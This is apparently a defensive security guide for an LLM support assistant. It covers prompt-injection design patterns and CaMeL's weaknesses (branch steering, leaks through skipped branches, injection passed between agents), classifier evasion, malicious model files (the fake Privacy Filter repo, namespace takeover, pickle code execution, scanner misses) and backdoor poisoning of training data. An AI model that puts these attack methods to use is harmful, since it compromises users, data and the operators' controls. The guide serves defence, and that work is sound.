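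The new rules make the assistant less useful. Suppose it receives 600 genuine refund requests a month, of which 36 come from unrecognised addresses, 24 involve expired cards and 18 are second claims within 90 days. Staff must now handle 78 requests, or 13%, that the old tool would have paid. At four minutes each, that takes about five hours a month, which is well worth it to remove the first two harms in the table. The extra work might not be worthwhile for a tool whose worst outcome was a wrong label on a ticket.

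*Bounded Agents* reports that, across a broader range of tasks, its permission system lowers performance by 8.6 percentage points when run interactively. In repeated live tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87% of office tasks while under attack.

### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

Having a person approve every refund would be simpler, but the objection is that people stop reading the requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, and quotes the company's explanation that approval fatigue makes people stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests may have been harmless. The important measure is how often people reject harmful requests, which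 the approval rate doesn't show.

The team can measure how often staff catch bad refunds by planting harmless test cases in the approval queue. If staff catch 40 of 50 planted refunds, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The redesign should raise that rate because it sends staff about four exceptions each working day instead of nearly thirty refunds.

An attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the screen is misleading. The ticket screen should show the item, price, card and earlier refunds from the company's own records, and keep the model's explanation clearly separate. The approval must apply only to the exact request on the screen. To check this, a tester approves an £18 refund, changes the amount to £28 before the payment goes out, and confirms that the system refuses it.

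Confirmation works poorly for subtle changes to text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in non-printing characters. They also reject skipping review for email within an organisation, because an injected message could ask a colleague to approve a dangerous action. A security reviewer can count confirmation as a safeguard for rare, consequential decisions where the approver has independent facts to check, but it can't make up for a lookup tool that opens every customer's record.

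### Six patterns for designing an agent

The controls so far restrict what each tool accepts. Engineers can also restrict which text influences the model's choice of tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and other organizations describe six ways to do this.

| Pattern | Rule | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action from the list |
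| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the details of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| LLM map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; a second reads the text but has no tools | Change the value that the second model returns |
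| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then calls tools and tool-less models | Change the data passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's text after turning it into a request | Influence the request itself |

Plan-then-execute is easy to misapply to the support assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The assistant plans one calendar lookup and one email before it opens the calendar, so hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third step. The pattern does not protect against instructions in the user's own request. In customer support, the request is an email that an attacker may have written, so if the model planned from that email, the attacker could choose the steps.

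A safer version of the assistant follows a plan that developers wrote in advance. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with three fields: the type of complaint, the item and the remedy the customer wants. Each field accepts only listed values. Ordinary code then decides whether to look up an order, request a refund or pass the ticket to staff. Another model writes the reply from the form, the order and the help articles, without seeing the email. This combines the dual-LLM and context-minimisation patterns. An injected email can still produce a false complaint, but it can't add an action to the plan or insert a sentence into the reply. The code must also leave customers' delivery notes out of the order details it passes on.

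This makes the assistant less flexible. It can't acknowledge that the broken kettle was a wedding present, and complaints that fit no category go to a person. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a feature that sends money and personal data in response to messages from strangers. The ten case studies that accompany the patterns discuss such trade-offs only qualitatively, with no measured attack rates, so the team still has to test its own version.

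### How CaMeL separates plans from data

A fixed form suits a narrow job. A staff assistant that handles many kinds of request needs to write new plans, and CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed for that. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it combines the dual-LLM pattern with a record of where every value came from. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant to tell a customer which depot is holding a parcel. A privileged model sees that request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

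```
note    = latest_courier_note(ticket)
depot   = quarantined_model("Find the depot address", note)
person  = customer_for(ticket)
send_email(person.email, "Your parcel is at " + depot)
```

The privileged model never receives the courier's note. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the note and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value. If the note contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may return nonsense, but the program has no step that fetches a customer list.

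The attacker can still put a false address into `depot`. To limit such attacks, the interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a security policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call. One policy might accept recipients only from the customer database. Another might require the depot to match a list the courier supplied when it signed its contract. Someone has to write these policies, and without them CaMeL protects the order of the steps but not the data inside them.

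CaMeL trusts the request it plans from. If the company passed a stranger's email to the privileged model, it would lose the main protection.

### The cost of CaMeL, and what 2026 work has changed

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL had a near-zero attack success rate and high task completion in early tests on AgentDojo. They also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this, and defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of them.

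Later measurements on other tasks vary widely. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave 112 industrial-maintenance tasks to groups of cooperating agents. Running CaMeL on each agent, with no security policies configured, reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In a comparison by *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's makers ran this comparison with adapted software, so it probably puts CaMeL at a disadvantage. The smaller drop for stronger models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* is encouraging,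 but a company should measure the drop on its own tasks, with its policies on.

CaMeL's creators acknowledged that they had no formal proof of its security and called this a "crucial direction" for further work, as Garby and colleagues report. The later work found that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "poor" only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, and a later step can send an email that reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries a program after a policy blocks it, which lets an attacker learn a little from each refusal. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked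 runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap between agents. They asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent read a database containing a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The proposed fix passes instructions and data through separate channels and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with the fix, so the gap let few attacks through in this fixed set.

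Other researchers have tried to make fixed plans more flexible:

- Nikolaou and colleagues check a plan before any tool runs, for example to confirm that an approval always comes before a dangerous action. If the check fails, the model gets the failing sequence and can repair its plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.
- *Kaer* (2026) lets a planner try again after a failure but shows it only a standard failure message, never an agent's own text. It solved the same 8 of 14 tasks with two GPT-5.6 models. The unsolved tasks typically needed facts that emerged while the agents worked, such as where some data was stored.
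- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that click through websites and programs. Their plans contained about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack, which they call branch steering, that works even when the agent's plan is fixed. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it without adding a step. Similarly, an email to the support assistant could make the form say "damaged" instead of "late", which leads to a refund that the rules allow. The limits inside the refund tool are therefore still necessary.

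Odersky and colleagues instead have their agents write programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can reject code that would send classified data to an unauthorised place. They report no significant loss in task performance. The approach is better suited to an agent that already writes code than to an assistant with three simple tools.

### What to credit to classifiers

Engineers can add a classifier to an existing feature in days to screen text entering or leaving the main model, whereas a redesign around CaMeL could take months. Hostile text must then mislead both the classifier and the main model. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes that did a similar job cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters. A company that receives the same copied attack a thousand times has good reason to block at least some of the copies before they reach its assistant.

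Relying on a detector is risky because a determined attacker can rewrite a message until it passes, as Nasr and colleagues showed with detectors that had looked strong in earlier tests. Setting the detector to block more text can also stop legitimate work. Li and colleagues found that two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, struggled to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, and task completion fell to near zero. Customer email is full of legitimate instructions, such as "please refund the kettle and send the receipt to my work address". If the shop receives 1,000 genuine emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate delays ten customers daily. If it also receives two hostile emails a day and the detector catches both, ten of the twelve alerts are still false.

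A reviewer can credit a classifier with reducing the number of common attacks and alerting staff to attempts. The credit should depend on the classifier's false-alarm rate on the company's own email and its results against attacks that testers revised to get past it. A classifier should never lower the estimate of how much harm one successful injection could do, and if it is a path's only protection, the reviewer should still enter "none" in the "existing control" column of the path table. The reviewer can, however, enter an exact rule in ordinary code as a control. For example, the mail software might block any reply containing another customer's phone number. The entry should note that this rule won't catch a number written out in words.

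## Verifying a model file before loading it

The limits on tools and permissions work only if the company controls the server that enforces them. A model file that runs hostile code while it loads can take over that server without sending any tool requests. In the support assistant, the file that poses this risk is Quillmark Base, the ticket sorter's base model, which the engineers downloaded from a public hub.

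A reviewer must check whether Quillmark published the file, whether loading it can run code, and whether the model will behave well. These questions need separate answers because a genuine file may be in a format that can run code, and an impostor may distribute weights in a format that doesn't allow this. Either file may contain a backdoor, which the team can only look for by testing the data and the model. The checks here cover the file's origin and whether loading it can run code.

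### Impersonated and abandoned names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and redacts personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an account named Open-OSS was offering a fake version on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, describes the fake in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. It differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script.

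The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the command had a name suggesting it verified checksums.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. A scanner that checked only weight files would have missed the attack, because the hostile code was in an ordinary script. Reading the script would have revealed the download but not the final command, which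 the attacker could change at any time without touching the repository.

A correct name can also be dangerous if someone else has taken it over. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, such as `quillmark/quillmark-base`. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name and publish models under it. The researchers, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each platform, they took over one such name and uploaded a replacement model that connected back to their machine. Both platforms deployed the replacement, which gave the researchers access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to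 names an attacker could claim.

Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano warn that any organisation that fetches models by name alone is still at risk. If Quillmark deleted its account, the company's next download would fail and an engineer would probably notice. If Quillmark transferred the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face would redirect requests for the old name, and the sorter would keep working until a stranger registered `quillmark`. A reviewer can check for this by requesting every model name in the company's code, including any in default settings and comments, and investigating those that fail or redirect. An adapter's configuration file usually names its base model too, which some loading software downloads automatically.

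If the download script requests the exact commit recorded in the sorter's inventory entry, nobody can silently replace the model. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which computes a commit's identifier from its contents. Someone who took over the name couldn't in practice publish different files under the old identifier, so the download would fail rather than fetch the replacement.

The file can also change after the company has checked it. VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison ML Models* reports a flaw that Unit 42 found in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. An attacker with no access to the victim's project could have swapped an uploaded model for a poisoned one, because the software used predictable names for its storage and didn't check who owned that storage. Google released the permanent fix on 15 April 2026. A team should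 therefore compare hashes again on the machine that loads the model.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

A fixed commit, like a hash, doesn't show who made the files. An engineer who chose the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same hostile script every time. A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification and software tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this to a whole model folder:

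1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file, including the configuration and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature and manifest together in a small file that accompanies the model.
4. The customer's tool verifies the signature, checks that it came from the expected signer, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

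The manifest for Quillmark Base might contain these entries:

```
config.json          3e8a…90
pytorch_model.bin    9f2c…e1
tokenizer.json       c417…5b
```

If an attacker changed a single setting in `config.json`, the file's hash would no longer match the one in the manifest. If the attacker also edited the manifest, the signature check would fail. An extra script wouldn't appear in the manifest, so the team should make the tool reject unlisted files. Signing only the weights would leave the other files open to tampering.

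The publisher can sign a model file with a long-lived key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an existing login, such as an email account or an automated build system, and issues a certificate that expires within minutes, so the publisher has no long-lived key that could be stolen. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which the publisher can monitor for signatures it didn't make.

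Checking for the expected signer is the step a hurried engineer is most likely to get wrong. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their repository with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. The company must decide in advance which identity to accept as Quillmark's, for example `release@quillmark.example`, based on Quillmark's own website or a contract. An identity copied from the model card proves nothing, because whoever faked the card could have listed their own identity there.

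A valid signature from the right signer doesn't prove that a file is safe. Quillmark could sign a file that runs code when it loads, or a model it unknowingly trained on poisoned data. An attacker who broke into Quillmark's build system could have it sign a hostile release, much as the LiteLLM attacker used stolen publishing credentials. An old release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature. The signature does protect the company if someone breaks into the hub, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, because the intruder could replace the files but couldn't sign them as Quillmark.

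Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google, which helped develop the signing tool, has worked on bringing signatures to Kaggle, which it owns. Hugging Face can mark a commit as verified if its author signed it with a personal key, and a publisher can upload an OpenSSF signature as an ordinary file, but the hub requires neither. A reviewer therefore has to check each model for a signature, and many downloads won't have one.

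### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. It can represent almost any object, which made it convenient for researchers who wanted to save a half-trained model along with its settings. To achieve this, it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out when a program loads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, explain that these instructions can import almost any Python function and call it with arguments from the file. An ordinary model and a hostile one can use the same three steps:

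| Step | Ordinary model | Hostile file |
|---|---|---|
| Import a function | One that rebuilds an array of numbers | One that runs operating-system commands |
| Supply its arguments | The array's size and the location of its data | The attacker's command |
| Call it | The weights appear in memory | The command runs with the permissions of the loading program |

The format does not prohibit anything in the right-hand column. The harm occurs before the model processes any input, so testing the model's answers afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

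The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, has no instructions to carry out. A safetensors file starts with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The entry for the layer that produces the sorter's 14 labels might look like this:

```
"classifier.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [14, 1024],
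                      "data_offsets": [0, 57344]}
```

The 14 × 1,024 numbers take four bytes each, or 57,344 bytes in total, so the loading program can check that the shape and the positions agree before it copies anything. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support the format's reputation. GGUF, which is common among people who run language models on their own computers, also restricts its files to data.

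Pickle has nevertheless remained common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later figure suggests that a company choosing a recent model can usually avoid the format. The difference between the two surveys doesn't measure a fall in use, because the later one left out older repositories, where pickle is probably most common.

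Pickle files can also turn up next to safer ones. Some publishers keep an old pickle copy of weights they have since released as safetensors. Kellas and colleagues also saw developers who fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models distribute their training settings as an extra pickle file. The support engineers' training run could have left such a file beside the sorter's adapter. If so, the engineers should delete it, because it isn't needed to sort tickets.

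### Custom code, templates and loading software

A model repository can contain harmful code even if its weights are safe. Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so the publisher includes Python files that define it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs those files only if the engineer sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which many publishers tell users to do in the model card. The code can then do anything a pickle file can. The ticket sorter should load its model with this option off. If a model can't run without the option, an engineer has to review the code as they would any other outside contribution and keep an unchanged copy of the version they reviewed.

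Chat models also come with a template, a short file that arranges the system prompt and messages into the form the model expects. Templates are usually written in Jinja, which can contain logic as well as text. In 2024 a flaw in the llama-cpp-python library (CVE-2024-34359) allowed a template inside a GGUF file to run code on the machine that loaded it, even if the weights were harmless. A template could also add an instruction to every conversation without running any code, so the reviewer should read the template. The sorter only labels text and needs no chat template.

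The loading software can also have flaws. PyTorch, the library that most open models rely on, has a "weights-only" mode that is supposed to make pickle files safe to load. A vulnerability disclosed in 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even in that mode. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6, and the package list in the sorter's inventory entry shows whether the company runs an affected version. The team needs to check other formats individually. Kellas and colleagues note that ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, but they knew of no real attacks.

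### Scanners, restricted loaders and isolated loading

A company that has to accept a pickle file can reduce the risk in several ways. It can use a scanner to check the file for anything suspicious without loading it. It can use a restricted loader, which carries out the file's instructions but blocks functions that aren't on an approved list. It can also load the file on an isolated machine, where hostile code may still run but can do little harm.

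PyTorch's weights-only mode is a restricted loader that allows only a fixed list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the mode would refuse. To load such a model, users have to relax the protection, and some libraries turn it off for them. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library by analysing its source code to work out which functions its models need. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only when something tries to use it, so a leftover training setting doesn't stop a benign model from loading.

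In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and correctly loaded 201 of 252 benign ones (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's weights-only mode. It slowed loading by less than 3% on average. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. PickleBall can't stop an attacker who finds a harmful way to combine approved functions, but the researchers knew of no such attack.

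PickleBall's advantage depends on the type of model. All 95 benign files that PyTorch's mode failed to load came from four libraries, for language tagging, speech and image recognition. The mode loaded all 76 models from `sentence_transformers`, a popular library for comparing texts. A text classifier like the ticket sorter will probably load in PyTorch's mode too, so the team would not have to maintain custom lists.

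Scanning is harder because it requires judging a file's purpose. Most scanners check the names of the functions a file imports, but the same function can be harmless in one model and malicious in another. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of the files in the DITTO survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Many were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function for looking up part of an object by name, which attackers also use.

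The DITTO scanner is designed to determine what a model file does with each function. It starts the normal loading process, so it finds the same pickle instructions that the library would run, but it intercepts them and works through them without performing any risky import or call. It then discards routine steps, which on average reduces about 3,000 recorded steps to 400, and passes the rest to an LLM, which classifies whether they appear to be rebuilding a model or carrying out an attack. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 benign files, DITTO detected all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones.

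Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, inserted each of three types of working attack into 1,000 popular models and ran five open-source tools on the resulting 3,000 malicious files. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, and in 63% of the tests with the type that was hardest to detect. All three types need something besides the model file, such as an extra package that the victim installs by following the instructions. In the hardest type, the extra software makes a function on the tools' approved lists dangerous, so the model file itself looks ordinary.

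The table combines the results of the three studies. Each cell gives the share of malicious files missed, then the share of benign files flagged or refused.

| Tool | PickleBall test (2025) | ShadowPickle test (July 2026) | DITTO test (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 10.7%, 6.3% | 100%, 0% | 8.4%, 4.9% |
| PickleScan (scanner) | Not tested | 100%, 0% | 0%, 28.7% |
| Fickling (scanner) | Not tested | 0%, 94.5% | 1.2%, 99.5% |
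| ModelTracer (loads the file and watches it) | 47.6%, 0% | 10.6%, 0% | Not tested |
| PyTorch weights-only mode (restricted loader) | 0%, 37.7% | 32.0%, 1.8% | Not tested |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 0%, 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO (scanner with an LLM) | Not tested | Not tested | 0%, 0.7% |

PickleScan missed every malicious file in one study and none in another, so its detection rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The scoring may also have affected the results. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded samples to Hugging Face, the hub's version of PickleScan marked two of the three attack types as suspicious but not the hardest one. A team that treats "suspicious" as a pass will get much worse results than one that investigates every warning. Fickling's near-perfect detection is not very useful because it flags almost every file.

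The DITTO column counts only the files that each tool could scan, and ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of all files. It could read 83 of the 92 malicious files and missed 7 of those, which is the 8.4% miss rate. The other nine produced no verdict. If a company's download script treated "could not scan" as "nothing found", 16 of the 92 (17%) would get through. The script should reject any file that the scanner can't process.

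DITTO has the best figures, but the researchers who built it also assembled the test. By subtraction, 83 of the test's 92 malicious files came from the PickleBall collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence. No one appears to have tried DITTO on the ShadowPickle attacks. It uses PyTorch's approved list to decide which steps are routine, so it could well discard the evidence of the hardest type of attack.

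DITTO's results also depend on which LLM it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. The LLM also reads attacker-written text, which exposes the scanner to prompt injection. Qin and colleagues tested one file that contained an instruction to ignore warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fixed attack.

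False alarms can cause the same fatigue as approval requests. Suppose the company scans 500 pickle files a year and one is malicious. At the rates in the DITTO test, PickleScan would wrongly flag about 143 files and DITTO three or four. A team that can choose its models would avoid most of this work by refusing pickle files where a safetensors version exists.

The team loads the file in a sandbox, in this case a temporary machine with no network connection, and deletes the machine afterwards. Isolation helps even when the team doesn't recognise an attack, because hostile code has nothing to steal and no way to send data out. A file that does nothing suspicious in the sandbox may still be unsafe, since some malware checks whether it is in a test environment before acting. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for several kinds of virtual machine. Pradhan and colleagues found that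 adding such a check made their hardest attack even harder to detect.

### The check sequence for the ticket sorter

Suppose Quillmark publishes its base model only as a signed pickle file. A reviewer would put it through six steps before the sorter uses it:

1. **Pin the revision.** The download script requests the full identifier of commit `4be19c7` and fetches only the files on a short list. It doesn't run scripts from the repository or install packages that the model card recommends.
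2. **Verify the files.** The script checks the signature, the expected signer and every hash, and stops if it finds an unlisted file.
3. **Scan them.** A scanner examines the pickle file. Any warning, error or timeout sends the file to a person.
4. **Convert the weights.** On a temporary machine with no network connection or passwords, the current version of PyTorch loads the file in weights-only mode and saves the numbers as safetensors.
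5. **Load without network access.** A second machine, also offline, loads the converted model with custom code turned off and labels a set of old tickets.
6. **Store an internal copy.** The company saves the original, the converted file, the signature and the scan report in its own storage. Production servers load the model only from there.

Refusing extra packages in the first step would have stopped the ShadowPickle attacks that rely on them. This should rarely cause trouble, because Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 package lists in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. If the sorter needs a package, the engineers can add it through the company's normal review, with an exact version and hash.

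If Quillmark didn't sign its models, the second step would be weaker. The engineers could follow a link from Quillmark's official website to its Hugging Face account and ask Quillmark to confirm the hash. They should then record the origin as "unsigned" in the inventory.

Conversion removes the pickle instructions, but it also changes the file, so Quillmark's signature no longer covers the result. The company should record the new hash next to the original `9f2c…e1` and sign the converted folder. A separate program can confirm that every array has the same values in both files, since conversion at the same precision shouldn't change any of them. But if hostile code got past the scan and the restricted loader, it could have altered the weights during conversion, and a comparison on the same machine might not reveal that. When a publisher offers its own signed safetensors file, the team should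 use that file instead of converting.

The adapter goes through most of the same steps, even though the company made it. The engineers save it as safetensors, sign it, and point its configuration to the internal copy of Quillmark Base instead of a name on Hugging Face. Otherwise the server might download the base model again and bypass every check.

The team should test the sequence itself with files that ought to fail:

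| Test file | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `config.json` with one character changed | Verification stops |
| A correct folder signed by a different person | Verification stops, although the signature is valid |
| A correct folder with an extra script | Verification stops |
| A damaged file that the scanner can't read | The file goes to a person |
| A harmless pickle file that tries to contact an internal test address | The restricted loader refuses it, and the test address receives nothing |

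The team should test the last file again with the restricted loader turned off. The test address should still receive nothing, because the machine has no network connection. If a request does arrive, the isolation has failed, which the team would not discover if the loader blocked the file first.

Finally, a tester blocks the production server's access to Hugging Face and restarts the sorter. If it doesn't start, something is still trying to download from there.

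## Testing for poisoned data and backdoored models

Quillmark's signature shows who published the ticket sorter's base model, and the conversion to safetensors stops the file from running code. Neither shows whether someone tampered with the model's training text. A poisoned sorter could label thousands of tickets correctly but mislabel every ticket containing a phrase the attacker chose. So the team has to test the data and the weights as well as the files, and how much it can test depends on where the poison could have entered.

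### Four places where poison can enter

| Place | How an attacker could reach it | What the company can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Publish web pages that a model developer later collects | Only what Quillmark and Fernlea disclose about their sources |
| Fine-tuning data | Send complaints that become training tickets, or change tickets and labels from inside the company | All 48,000 tickets behind the adapter, with their labels and history |
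| Weights | Train a backdoor into a model before uploading it | The weights and internal activity of Quillmark Base and the adapter, but not of Fernlea Chat |
| Retrieval store | Add or edit a help article | Every article, its edit history and the passages behind each reply |

Poisoned training data alters a model's weights, while a poisoned article leaves them unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds stored memory, startup prompts, skills and plugins to the places where someone can plant lasting instructions around a clean model. The repair depends on the location, since replacing Fernlea Chat wouldn't remove a false help article and restoring the article wouldn't fix a poisoned adapter.

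Running the model on a server with no network access also limits the harm, because the model can't send data anywhere by itself, whatever its weights contain. At worst, a backdoor in the sorter could make staff overlook a complaint.

### False articles and planted instructions

Suppose an intruder changes the returns period in a help article from 30 days to 60. Fernlea Chat reads the article and repeats the wrong figure. The text contains no instruction for an injection detector to find, so only someone who knows the real policy can spot the error. The team can keep a list of important facts, such as the returns period, the phone number and the approved web addresses, where article editors can't change it. A script then compares every edited article with the list. The team can also put a fixed set of customer questions to the staging assistant after each edit and have a person read any answer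 that changed.

An intruder could instead add a sentence telling the model to send anyone who mentions a kettle to a fake returns page. The earlier tests cover this kind of attack, a prompt injection, but a stored instruction can take effect only when a particular topic comes up, so a tester who asks only about late parcels would never trigger it. The reviewer should read the article's full source, including hidden text, and question any sentence that addresses the model instead of the customer.

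Either kind of text does harm only when the software retrieves it, so an attacker will probably write an article that matches many questions. The team can run last month's customer emails through the retrieval system and count how often each article appears. They should investigate any article that appears more often than its topic would explain, such as one about descaling kettles that turns up for a fifth of all emails.

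### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. That would protect large models, because even a small percentage of their data is more text than an attacker could practically plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

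Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. At the standard ratio, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

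In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The fine-tuning results matter most for the support assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it performed about as well on standard benchmarks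 as one fine-tuned on clean data. A company therefore can't rely on more tickets to dilute the poison, or on an ordinary accuracy test to reveal it.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is not a general threshold. Teaching an agent to misuse a tool in a particular situation might take more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that follows. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave chosen phrases negative associations. A reviewer should conclude from the study that the risk depends on the number of poisoned records, and should measure how many it takes to affect the company's own model.

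### Why spot checks fail

Suppose a developer collects 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read a random sample of 10,000. Each document in the sample has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being poisoned, so the probability that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^10,000, or about 2.5%. To raise that probability to 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents.

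The company's ticket collection is much smaller, so sampling works better.

| Poisoned tickets among 48,000 | Chance that a sample of 500 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93% | About 570 |
| 50 | 41% | About 2,800 |
| 10 | 10% | About 12,400 |

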